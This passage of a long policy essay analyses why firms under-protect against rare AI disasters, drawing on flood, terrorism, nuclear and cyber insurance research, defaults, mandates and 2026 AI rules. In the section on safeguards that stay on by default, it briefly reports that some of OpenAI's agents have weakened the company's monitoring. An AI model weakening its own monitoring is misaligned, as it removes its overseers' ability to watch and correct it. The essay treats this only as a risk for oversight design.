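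Desai illustrates this with two shuttle flights. On an Atlantis mission, a piece of insulation broke off and damaged a booster, but the flight succeeded and NASA did little to investigate. Insulation also broke off during Columbia's launch, and NASA lost the shuttle and all seven crew members. The investigation that followed recommended 29 changes.

An AI firm that has never had a disaster can learn only from its successes, and launch organizations lost that kind of knowledge fastest. Good safety work can add to the problem. In *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*, Liu and Triantis simulate a firm whose attention to safety rises after an error and then fades. Simulated firms that emphasized safety more had fewer errors, and so built up less knowledge from failure. The simulation uses no data from real firms, and its equations assume that forgetting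 occurs. Still, the bank could have the same problem, since a monitor that prevents every failure leaves its managers with no failures to cite at renewal.

### No peak to fall from

Forgetting cannot explain why firms neglect an AI risk from the start, because protection can fade only if an organization once had it. The homeowners in these studies were responding to a flood, and the companies to a drug error or a lost rocket. A firm that has never had an AI disaster or bought a monitor has no such response to fade. It is more like Gallagher's communities before the flood, where take-up was neither rising nor falling. The flood study measures changes from that level and does not explain why it was so low.

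The flood results are more useful as a forecast of what firms might do after a first AI disaster. We should expect protection to surge, even at firms that only heard about the disaster in the news, and then decline over several years. One reason to doubt the decline is that New Yorkers just outside the flood zone kept their policies for at least nine years. Like most AI firms, they had no obligation to insure and probably had little experience of the disaster.

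But those New Yorkers had cheap insurance throughout. After an AI disaster, insurers could raise prices or withdraw cover, as they did with terrorism insurance after 2001. Firms might then drop their insurance because of its price, even if they remembered the disaster clearly. Spending on safeguards such as monitoring would be a better measure of what they remember, because insurers can't withdraw those safeguards.

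OpenAI may provide an early case. The safeguards it announced in August 2026 make its training more expensive, so someone at the company will regularly have a reason to question them. It is too early to tell whether the safeguards will last, because they are less than four months old and voluntary flood insurance took about five years to fall back to its old level.

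## Whether defaults and long contracts would fix it

Flood cover lapses partly because a policy ends unless its owner renews it. An insurer could change this default (what happens when nobody acts) so that cover continues unless the owner cancels. The change costs little and leaves owners free to choose, so it is an attractive remedy if people neglect rare risks or lose interest in them.

### How a default changes what people buy

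Defaults work most simply through inertia, because keeping a default takes no effort, while changing it means reading the terms and making a decision. People may also take a default as advice, since an insurer that includes flood cover seems to think a sensible owner would want it. Regret could matter too, because owners who have to cancel cover can picture a flood the year after, whereas those who have to ask for it think about the extra bill.

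In *Default options and insurance demand*, Robinson, Botzen and colleagues (2021) asked 1,187 Dutch and British homeowners to imagine buying a house with a 1 in 1,250 yearly chance of flooding. Flood cover cost €64 a year, equal to the expected loss. Half the participants could add it to a policy against fire and burglary. The other half had a policy that already included it and could remove it.

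Including flood cover by default raised the share of Dutch participants who insured by 17 to 18 percentage points, from a little over half, but had no overall effect in the UK. Few of the Dutch participants had ever bought flood insurance or been flooded, while British home policies normally cover floods and 9% of the British participants had been flooded. Once the researchers accounted for these differences in experience, the gap between the countries was no longer significant. The default made people who had been flooded less likely to insure, perhaps because they resented the pressure, though only about 50 of the British participants had been flooded.

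Expected regret and the feeling that cover was too expensive explained 34% to 37% of the default's effect in the Dutch study, and regret accounted for most of that. Participants answered questions about both just after choosing, so some may have reported feelings that justified their choice. The rest of the effect could reflect inertia or people taking the default as advice. Effort probably mattered little, because everyone saw the price with and without flood cover, and people who found the choice easy responded to the default as much as anyone else.

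Like the Dutch homeowners, a firm at risk of an unprecedented AI failure has neither suffered the disaster nor bought insurance against it. The odds in the survey were also close to the bank's 1 in 1,000, but none of the respondents paid a premium.

Actual buyers responded to a default too. *Encouraging Resiliency With Auto-Enrollment in Supplemental Flood Insurance Coverage* (Conell-Price, 2021) describes a field study of FloodReady, an optional addition to a private flood policy. FloodReady cost $35 a year and paid up to $10,000 toward rebuilding with flood-resistant materials. Between June 2019 and February 2020, the insurer enrolled 30% of applicants automatically, and the rest had to ask for it. Automatic enrollment raised predicted take-up from 12% to 35%.

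The insurer chose whom to enroll by region and date, not at random, so the researchers also used sales from the previous year, when every applicant had to ask for FloodReady. Take-up was similar in both regions that year, so a lasting regional difference is an unlikely explanation. A bigger limitation is that these people were already buying flood insurance and $35 is a small sum. Even so, about two-thirds of the people the insurer enrolled removed the extra cover.

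In Canada, the design of the insurance seems to have mattered more than the default. Kunreuther, Conell-Price and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of a Government Risk Pool and an Opt-Out Framing*, offered homeowners in British Columbia and Quebec different versions of earthquake cover. A plan that shared the risk between government and private insurers raised the likelihood of buying by 151% compared with the existing private plan. Under the same plan, people were more than 1.6 times as likely to have cover when it was included and they could drop it for a discount than when they had to add it. If that figure compares odds, a default would raise a take-up rate of 40%, for example, to about 52%. If it compares shares, the rate would rise to 64%.

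### Long contracts, bundles and longer horizons

A long contract gives people fewer chances to drop their protection. A five-year policy would remove four renewal decisions, and automatic renewal could then make continued cover the default. A default alone may weaken if people have to choose again every year. Robinson and colleagues cite a health insurance experiment by Krieger and Felder (2013) in which the default's effect faded in later rounds.

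Long contracts may only postpone the decline, though. After Hurricane Sandy, many New Yorkers held flood policies for the three years that aid rules required, then dropped them when the price rose.

An insurer that promised the bank a fixed premium for five years would also have to price the risk from AI models that nobody has trained yet. It would probably charge more for that uncertainty, or insist on a new price whenever the bank changed models. If the contract allowed repricing, the bank could not lose coverage by forgetting to renew, but a price rise could still lead it to cancel.

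A five-year contract for the monitor would cost the bank $1 million. The monitor would save $250,000 a year, so it would have to work for at least four of the five years to pay for itself. A new model could make it useless sooner, so the bank needs the right to replace an outdated monitor without a gap in protection.

Bundling a rare risk with common ones is meant to overcome threshold neglect. If a buyer ignores any chance below 1 in 500, a policy that also covers likelier losses might still get the buyer's attention. Robinson and Botzen (2023), in *Can we nudge insurance demand by bundling natural disaster risks*, tested this with 597 of the same Dutch and British homeowners. They asked how much people would pay to insure against three losses, separately and together:

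| Loss | Yearly chance | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Flood | 1 in 1,250 | €80,000 |
| Fire | 1 in 2,000 | €128,000 |
| Burglary | 1 in 100 | €6,400 |

The chance of at least one loss was about 1 in 89, almost all of it from burglary. If a cutoff were the main problem, people should have offered more for the joint policy than for the three separate ones. Instead, British homeowners offered less, and the Dutch offers did not differ significantly. Of the people who would not pay the fair price for flood cover alone, only 18% of the Dutch and 8% of the British would pay the fair price for the joint policy.

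Earlier results were mixed. Robinson and Botzen report that subjects in the urn experiments of the 1970s would spend 30% more on joint cover than on separate policies, but Schoemaker and Kunreuther (1979) found that people willing to pay less for joint cover outnumbered those willing to pay more. In all these studies, people named a price for each policy. A bundle may work better when buyers don't think about its parts. About 95% of British homeowners have flood cover, because insurers include it as standard and mortgage lenders require it. Yet only 39% of the British participants in the default survey said they had it. Most people can therefore be insured against a disaster without having considered the risk.

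Restating the probability over a longer period makes people consider the risk without changing the policy. Over 25 years, the bank's 1 in 1,000 yearly chance becomes about 1 in 40, and the monitor would reduce it to about 1 in 80. Researchers tested this in six online experiments with real payoffs. In most of them, participants chose in each of 15 rounds between a small certain cost and a 1% chance of a much larger loss. People who saw the chance of a loss over a longer period chose protection more often, and the effect did not fade as they saw the results of each round. But longer periods also made them less sensitive to the size of the probability.

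The bank should also state the cost over the same period as the risk. The monitor would cost $5 million over 25 years, and a proposal that put the 25-year risk next to the one-year price would be misleading. No one can say what AI agents the bank will be using in 25 years, so a three-year horizon is easier to defend. The bank's risk over three years would still be above a cutoff of 1 in 500.

### What these remedies can and cannot reach

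| Remedy | Cause it might overcome | Where it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Protection by default | Nobody has considered the risk | Managers consider it and still gain by cancelling |
| Long contract | Managers lose interest after quiet years | The firm never bought protection |
| Bundle | Managers ignore each rare risk separately | Insurers exclude AI from the bundle |
| Longer horizon | Managers ignore any small yearly chance | The system changes too quickly to forecast |

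None of these remedies corrects bad incentives. The owners of the bank with only $100 million in assets would still be $150,000 a year better off if it cancelled a monitor it had by default. Defaults also do little when insurers won't sell cover, because there is no policy to enroll clients in.

A default can also leave some firms with too much insurance. A policy against the $500 million loss for $600,000 a year would suit the risk-averse firm with $1 billion but not the one with $100 billion. Robinson and colleagues suggest "smart defaults" that depend on each buyer's circumstances, and a firm's assets would be an obvious one to include. A default for the monitor is easier to set because at $200,000 it is worth buying for both firms.

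### Firms with brokers and lawyers

A large firm may have a broker to compare quotes and a lawyer to read the exclusions, and it will examine a $600,000 premium more carefully than a homeowner examines a $35 one. Expertise of this kind can make a default ineffective. Robinson and colleagues cite a study by Löfgren and others (2012) in which defaults for carbon offsets did not influence environmental economists at a conference. However, few corporate buyers know AI insurance as well as those economists knew carbon offsets, and a small deployer that buys a standard package may have no specialist at all.

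Defaults might even be stronger in firms because managers can be blamed for opting out. A manager who never asks for AI cover leaves no record of deciding against it. If the policy already includes AI cover, someone has to ask for its removal, and colleagues will remember who did if a disaster follows. I expect blame to matter more than inertia in a firm with a full-time risk manager.

Silent cover insured many firms by default, though nobody had planned it. The new AI exclusions reverse that default, so a firm that does nothing now loses cover and has to find and buy a policy to get it back.

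If firms are as passive as households, far fewer will have AI cover when policies exclude it by default than would have kept it at the same price had it been included. But an exclusion may prompt managers to think about the risk for the first time, if someone reads the renewal documents.

The existing evidence cannot separate these effects, because silent cover had no separate price and firms never had to decide whether to pay for it. A broker could run a better test by randomly assigning some clients to be offered a policy that includes AI cover, with a stated discount for removing it, and others to be offered the same cover as an addition for the same amount. Large and small firms might respond very differently.

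### Safeguards that stay on until someone lifts them

Safeguards can be defaults too. The bank's supplier could deliver its AI agents with the monitor already running, so that it stays on unless the bank turns it off. No underwriter has to agree to this, but someone has to decide who may turn the monitor off. The agents themselves might do it, since some of OpenAI's agents have weakened the company's monitoring.

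Anthropic adopted a temporary default for its own models in November 2026. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the commitment, which Anthropic is making "as an experiment". Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the whole industry to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend that period. Anthropic may also lengthen its own wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

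Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if kept up throughout a period of rapid AI progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimated delays are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. Häggström considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate because it would add up to only 84 days over six generations of models. Both judge the wait by how much it slows AI down, but its value as a safeguard also depends on what Anthropic's staff can find out about a model in two weeks.

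OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and again before release. If nobody carries out the review, the model stays where it is. Anthropic's wait ends after 14 days even if nobody has finished testing, so an unfinished check can hold a model back for much longer under OpenAI's rule. But a review can become a formality, especially if reviewers have no agreed standard for refusing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. According to the paper, the company was still working towards full safety cases, which are comprehensive arguments about risk based on evidence.

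Each company wrote its own rule and can change it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls Anthropic's steps voluntary and unilateral and hopes to formalize them over time. The commitment Häggström quotes identifies no one who may grant an exception and includes no penalty for breaking the rule.

A company will probably be most tempted to make an exception when the wait is most needed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. The more a new model could speed up research, the more progress the company loses each day it waits, and a large jump in ability also gives testers more to check.

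*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a rule under which developers could not grant their own exceptions. The developer would send an outside auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact version of a model. It could then use that version only for safety testing until a legal waiting period had passed, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident, and a standards or legislative body would then confirm or revoke the decision. These limits would cover nearly all internal use, whereas Anthropic's wait covers only research into new capabilities.

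The bank could apply the same principle without an outside auditor. Its manager earns $2,000 more a year if the bank cancels the monitor, so someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the savings should decide whether to cancel it.

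## Whether compulsory insurance would fix it

A bank's managers can opt out of a default but not a legal duty. To deal with rare disasters, governments have passed laws that make people at risk buy insurance, make insurers offer it, or require safeguards directly.

### When a mandate changes what the bank does

Suppose the law made every bank buy full cover for the $500 million loss, and insurers charged the expected loss of $500,000 a year. If the insurer can see that the $200,000 monitor is running, it can cut the premium by $250,000. Buying the monitor then saves the bank $50,000 a year. This is true even for the bank with $100 million in assets, which refused the monitor before because its customers would have borne most of the loss.

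If the insurer cannot tell whether the bank has the monitor, the premium stays at $500,000 either way and the bank has no reason to buy the monitor. The bank with $1 billion would have bought it if it bore the loss itself, so in this case compulsory insurance makes that bank less careful.

| Bank's assets | Yearly gain from buying the monitor, uninsured | Fully insured, insurer sees the monitor | Fully insured, insurer cannot see it |
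|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | −$150,000 | +$50,000 | −$200,000 |
| $1 billion | +$50,000 | +$50,000 | −$200,000 |

A visible discount should also work on managers who treat a 1 in 1,000 chance as zero, because they can still see that one bill is $250,000 lower than the other.

Insurers usually make clients bear part of each loss to keep them careful, but this gives clients little reason to guard against rare disasters. With a $10 million deductible, the monitor would save the bank only $5,000 a year in losses it pays itself. The deductible would have to reach $400 million to justify the monitor on its own. Inspections work better, provided they cost less than the $50,000 the bank and its insurer together gain from the monitor.

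The size of the required policy also matters. If the law required only $100 million of cover, the small bank and its insurer would together bear $200 million of the loss, and the monitor would save them $100,000 a year. The monitor would pay for itself only if the law required at least $300 million of cover.

An insurer can also refuse to cover a bank that has no monitor. Under a mandate, this is a serious threat because the bank could not legally run its AI agents without a policy.

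### Duties to buy: American homes and Italian firms

Since 1973, American law has required flood insurance on homes in mapped high-risk areas if the owner has a mortgage that is government-backed or from a federally regulated lender. Lenders have to enforce this, but for years many checked for a policy only when they made the loan, and owners let their cover lapse. After a flood in northern Vermont in 1998, federal officials found that 84% of affected homeowners in the high-risk zones had no flood insurance, and that the law had required 45% of those uninsured owners to have it.

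Congress tightened the rules in 1994, and a lender that finds a borrower without flood insurance must now notify the borrower and, after 45 days, buy a policy at the borrower's expense. Researchers at the RAND Corporation estimated in 2006 that 75% to 80% of the owners who had to buy flood insurance did so. Yet only about half of the single-family homes in high-risk areas were insured, partly because the law does not apply to people who own their homes outright.

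The flood program also requires safeguards directly. Residents can buy its insurance only if their community adopts minimum building rules, such as raising new houses above the expected flood level. The Federal Emergency Management Agency says that buildings that meet these rules have about 80% less flood damage. Some of that difference may come from the buildings' location and age, but raising a house continues to protect it even if its owner forgets the last flood and drops the insurance.

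Italy's 2024 budget law imposes a broader mandate, requiring businesses to insure their land, buildings and equipment against earthquakes, floods and landslides. Few Italian firms had such cover before. The government postponed the original deadline of the end of 2024, then staggered it by firm size, with large firms due in March 2025, medium ones in October 2025 and most small ones at the end of 2025.

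The Italian law also requires insurers to sell the cover, with fines of €100,000 to €500,000 for refusing, and a state-owned company can reinsure up to half of their losses. Uninsured businesses aren't fined, but they risk losing public subsidies. That threat is weak for a firm that receives no subsidies, and a firm that expects help after an earthquake anyway may not believe it.

A mandate on AI developers would be easier to enforce, because a regulator could check a handful of policies every year. A mandate on every business that uses AI would be more like the flood insurance requirement, and someone like a mortgage lender would have to check that each business was covered.

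### A duty to offer: terrorism insurance

After the September 2001 attacks, the problem was a shortage of insurers willing to sell terrorism cover. The premium per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold, according to Trout. The 2002 terrorism law therefore required insurers to offer cover but let businesses decline it. In return, the government agreed to share the largest losses.

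Under the terms Congress set in its 2015 and 2019 renewals, an insurer first pays terrorism losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines. If the attack costs insurers more than $200 million in total, the government then pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $500 million in terrorism claims would pay $260 million, and the government $240 million. Insurers and the government together pay no more than $100 billion a year.

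This revived the market, but buyers took time to return. About a quarter of the broker Marsh's clients bought terrorism cover in 2003, and the share did not pass half until 2005. Requiring insurers to offer cover also does not set the price, so an insurer could comply with a similar AI law by quoting a premium that nobody would pay.

The law did little to reward safeguards. The government charges insurers nothing in advance for its share of the risk, although it can later recover some of the money through surcharges on policyholders. If the government covered most of the bank's $500 million loss, the insurer would gain little from the monitor and have little reason to offer a discount for it. Trout makes a similar criticism of the American fund for oil spills, which raised its money mainly through a fixed tax per barrel, so careful and careless shippers paid the same rate.

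### Nuclear power, before and after Three Mile Island

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for insuring a new technology before its first catastrophe. Utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to hold liability insurance, placed liability for accidents on them, and promised government money for losses above the insured amount. Insurers pooled their capacity in what became American Nuclear Insurers.

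In 1975 Congress began to replace government funding for nuclear accident claims with the industry's own money. Since 2024, each large nuclear site has had to carry $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, every reactor's owner contributes up to about $166 million per reactor. After a $2 billion accident, the owners of roughly 95 reactors would share the remaining $1.5 billion, or about $16 million per reactor. Every operator therefore loses money if another's carelessness causes an accident that exceeds the private cover. The policy and the contributions together would cover about $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide who pays for anything beyond that.

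Trout's evidence that the insurers reward safety is fairly good. Their plant inspection ratings, which affect premiums, agree reasonably well with the government regulator's reports and with a private index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. That puts nuclear plants in the third column of the table above, where the insurer can see the monitor. But despite decades of experience, the insurers' maximum cover is not much higher than it was in 1957, after adjusting for inflation.

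The insurance that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required of nuclear plants did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose experts visit and grade every plant, only after that accident. A year later they formed a mutual insurer, now called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, to cover damage to their own plants and the cost of replacement power. The mutual requires its members to belong to the institute, and a poor grade can raise a plant's premium.

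### Trout's narrow mandate

Trout wants AI developers to form something like the nuclear mutual before their first catastrophe. He rejects a mandate for many developers and deployers to carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. He expects insurers to compete for that business, keep prices low, and wait for claims before studying the risk. They would exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it. The richest companies would meet the mandate through captives, which are insurers they own, so no outsider would judge their safety.

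| Feature | Mandate Trout rejects | Mandate Trout proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| Harms | Mostly small and frequent ones | Named catastrophes, such as infrastructure failure or biological attack |
| Cover per company | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Who may insure | Almost any insurer, including captives | A financially strong insurer, and no captives |

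His insurance contacts told him that a few specialist insurers might cover a few hundred million dollars, for an annual premium of about 6% to 10% of the coverage limit. Above $500 million, he expects the market to fail. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, with the threat that if developers did not, the government would force insurers to create a pool with much higher premiums. Developers could lend the mutual their engineers, as nuclear operators lend theirs to their institute. They would also share the benefit of any safety research the mutual funded, so rivals copying it would be less of a problem.

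Trout thinks competition, overconfidence and a shared reputation distort the choices of rich companies too, so the proposal does not depend on developers being unable to pay for the harm they cause. A captive insurer, which is owned by the company it insures, would have the same managers and biases as the developer.

If courts judge a developer's care by what the rest of the industry does, a mutual that insures the entire industry can keep claims down by keeping that standard low. It would help less careful developers catch up but would have less reason to fund research that raises the standard for everyone. Trout notes this danger and prefers strict liability, under which the insurer pays for an accident however careful everyone was.

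Under compulsory insurance, a developer could also save more by convincing the insurer that a safeguard works than by reducing the actual risk, because much of the premium would probably reflect the insurer's ignorance of that risk. At the quoted rate of 6%, $500 million of cover would cost $30 million a year. That would be 60 times the expected loss if the yearly chance of a full loss were 1 in 1,000, as at the bank, though nobody knows whether a developer's risk is that low.

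### The warning from cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that AI insurers would mostly fail to make developers safer. They base this on cyber insurance, which they think has largely failed to improve its clients' security in more than two decades.

Cyber insurers began with little data, because companies did not have to report most attacks and feared that reporting them would hurt their reputations. Insurers later collected data from claims, but attackers changed tactics. A wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who responded by doubling or tripling many clients' premiums.

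They also struggled to tell careful clients from careless ones. Most insurers rely on long questionnaires, which can show whether a company uses encryption but not whether it has set it up properly. An insurer that inspected clients more closely might lose them to a competitor. So insurers usually set premiums by a company's revenue or industry, and a company that spends more on security may save nothing on its premium. This is the situation in the last column of the table, where the insurer cannot see the company's monitor.

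Insurers often don't know which safeguards to demand, either. Lawyers running the investigation after an attack sometimes prefer not to record which defenses were in place, in case the victims sue. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to similarly help clients limit their liability, and perhaps to require symbolic safeguards that look good in court. An insurer that covered the bank might ask for a written policy on AI agents, which costs almost nothing, and never test whether the monitor stops a bad transfer.

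Trout accepts that insurers will struggle to price each developer's technology, but he thinks their record is better than this suggests. In 2017, the NotPetya attack cost insurers $3 billion, yet cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims that year. He blames the later surge in claims mainly on Covid-19, which sent employees home to work on poorly secured computers. But Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge from 2019, before the pandemic, so Covid-19 can explain only part of it.

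Profits do not show that insurers made anyone safer. As Trout admits, an insurer can charge enough in total to cover its claims without knowing which clients are careful. Exclusions for catastrophes also kept cyber claims down.

According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, insurers' worries about cyberattacks in the 2010s helped make it standard to require a second proof of identity besides a password (multi-factor authentication). Insurers can easily check for this safeguard, and many clients can adopt it in the same way. An insurance mandate would probably work better for safeguards like this than for the alignment of a new model.

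Even roughly priced insurance could reduce how much risk a company takes on. Without insurance, the bank with $100 million in assets expects to lose only $100,000 a year itself. It would run its AI agents if they earned $300,000 a year, even though the bank and its customers together would lose an average of $500,000. A compulsory premium of $500,000 a year would make it stop. To set that premium, the insurer needs to know only how much money the agents handle, which is far easier to measure than how well someone monitors them.

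Underground fuel tanks provide better evidence that compulsory insurance can reduce accidents. American law requires tank owners to show that they can pay to clean up leaks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011), whom Trout cites, studied a state that stopped paying through a public fund and left owners to buy private insurance priced by each tank's risk. Costly leaks fell by more than 20%. But insurers could judge a tank by its age and construction, and leaks were common enough to count, whereas an AI failure with no precedent gives insurers no similar features to judge and no past cases to count.

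### Insurers or auditors

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston and one of Trout's co-authors on the July 2026 study, compares compulsory insurance with another proposal. Several American bills would have developers hire licensed private organizations to check their safety. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Weil objects that a developer would choose the most lenient checker, as banks chose lenient credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A government able to catch every lenient checker could probably inspect the developers itself.

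An insurer loses its own money if it misjudges a developer. Weil adds that insurers could hire the same experts as auditors, and that the government would only have to set the amount of cover and ensure that insurers could pay. He thinks short contracts would keep up with the pace of AI. A policy would last a year, and a new frontier training run or the public release of a model's weights would prompt the insurer to reassess the developer.

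He also thinks insurers can price AI without knowing the exact chance of a disaster, because they can start high and charge less as developers reveal more. He calls the extra charge "a tax on opacity and misalignment", and says that if the charge slowed a company down, the system would be working. That is right if the premium is high because the model is dangerous, but if it is high because nobody can tell how dangerous the model is, a safe developer could pay as much as a dangerous one.

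Weil and his critics disagree mainly about whether insurers would learn to recognize a careful developer. Once the policies existed, researchers could test this by checking whether developers who paid higher premiums for the same cover went on to have more incidents and near-misses. Cyber insurers compete for clients, so they have had little reason to inspect them closely. A single mutual for developers could inspect them thoroughly without driving them to a rival, so Schwarcz and Wolff's objections apply somewhat less to Trout's design than to an ordinary market.

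Insurance also depends on liability law. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance alone will probably not make companies account for the harm they cause. A liability policy pays only what the client legally owes, so if the law did not make the bank pay for the further $500 million of harm to outsiders, no liability insurer would charge for that harm or try to prevent it.

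Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that stricter liability can hurt the people it is meant to protect if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the added safety is worth.

### Disasters too large for any insurer

Weil accepts that compulsory insurance would not put the right price on the worst disasters. An insurer that would pay at most $2 billion would gain only $1 million a year from a safeguard that halved a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster as costly as Covid-19, though society would gain billions.

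Part of his answer is that the same precautions prevent both large and small losses. Better protection against theft, stronger containment during tests, and closer monitoring of AI agents would have reduced the damage in this summer's breaches and might also stop something far worse. This seems right for a developer's own security, but it is less convincing for a safeguard such as testing whether a model can help someone design a virus, because such tests prevent few of the ordinary claims an insurer expects to pay.

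Weil has also proposed that courts award punitive damages after a near-miss, based on the disaster that almost happened. If the bank's agents went wrong and someone stopped the transfers, but there had been a 1 in 20 chance that nobody would, a court could award 1/20 of $500 million, or $25 million. Even the $100 million bank could pay that. If the monitor halved the chance to 1 in 40, the award would fall to $12.5 million. With agents that go wrong once in 50 years, the bank would expect the monitor to save it about $231,000 a year in awards, enough to justify the monitor. But the prospect of a $25 million award would also give the bank a reason to hide a near-miss.

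Several proposals would add money above what insurers can pay:

- Developers could share the cost of any catastrophe that one of them caused, as nuclear operators do. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a version modeled on the associations through which American insurers cover the debts of a failed competitor.
- The government could cover the losses itself and charge for it. Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory program with fees that depend on each developer's risk.
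- Congress could prepare a layered backstop like the Price-Anderson Act and introduce it in stages, as CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) recommends. CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a Washington think tank.

The first of these would make developers watch one another. The second would give them a reason to be careful only if officials could judge each company's risk, which cyber insurers could not do. CSIS proposes starting with a national database of AI incidents, because all pricing depends on such data. It reports that OpenAI's insurance is capped at roughly $300 million, 15% of what Trout's mandate would require.

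Compulsory insurance would not help with a disaster that leaves nobody able to pay or collect. Trout concedes that governments could not pay the damages for human extinction.

### Which explanations a mandate answers

Compulsory insurance is the best answer so far to threshold neglect and to protection that fades after quiet years, because companies must insure whatever their managers think of the risk. But insurers still have to take the risk seriously. Before 2001, they charged nothing for terrorism cover, and a mandate at that price would not have encouraged anyone to take precautions. Trout's requirement that the law name the catastrophes should help insurers plan for them. Life insurers, who plan for pandemics, came through Covid-19 fairly well, while many business interruption insurers had not considered long lockdowns and lost heavily.

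Compulsory insurance can also correct bad incentives, as it does for the $100 million bank, if the policy is large enough, the insurer can see the company's safeguards, and the law holds the company liable. It does not stop a race between developers, though a high enough premium might slow the race.

If no insurer sells coverage for rare AI failures, requiring companies to buy it would make things worse. Companies that couldn't get insured would have to stop the AI work the law covers, so the law would work as a ban. Lawmakers would also have to require insurers to offer coverage, provide a government backstop or set up a mutual insurer, as they did for terrorism and nuclear power.

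If large firms are right to go without insurance, a mandate makes them waste money. A bank with $100 billion would pay $600,000 a year for a policy worth $500,000 to it, which makes sense only if the insurer also makes the bank safer.

The third kind of duty, which requires the monitor itself, would cost that bank $200,000 and protect its customers regardless of what its managers believed or whether anyone sold insurance. But regulators would have to know that the monitor works and keep checking as the models change. A rule that still required last year's monitor would cost just as much but might not protect anyone.

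### What the law requires in December 2026

American lawmakers have mostly chosen to make developers publish their safety plans. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state laws and international rules as of June 2026, and finds that they commonly require developers to assess a model's risks, take steps to reduce them, adopt a safety framework, and publish it. Insurance is not among these common requirements. California and New York already had such laws when Illinois joined them in July (Dougherty, 2026, *Illinois Governor Signs AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*). Illinois goes furthest by requiring outside evaluations, which California and New York considered and dropped.

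California's law limits its penalty to $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. If such an incident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the penalty adds $1,000 to a developer's expected annual costs. Victims can still sue for far more under ordinary law. Schwarcz and Wolff support California's emphasis on reporting because reporting could produce the kind of data that cyber insurers lacked.

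Congress has considered several bills without passing a comprehensive AI law. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside assessors. It does not require insurance, but Weil suggests amending it to do so. In September, Senate negotiators discussed requiring AI firms to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and letting the government block some models (Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

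That draft addresses a gap in liability law. The Trump administration wants existing liability law to keep AI safe, but Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents establish whether the developer or the user pays when an AI agent causes harm. An insurer cannot sensibly price a liability policy until it knows which of them would owe the damages. The question is also unsettled in Europe, where the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive.

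The White House has relied on promises. On September 29, six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In early December, officials met the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) and set a deadline for hiring outside auditors (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that this deadline is December 31 and that the companies also have dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

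A company that misses the deadline would break a public promise but not the law. Weil's objection also applies to the accord's auditors, because the companies they judge will pay them. An auditor that wrongly approved a model might lose its reputation, but unlike an insurer, it would not owe the victims $2 billion.
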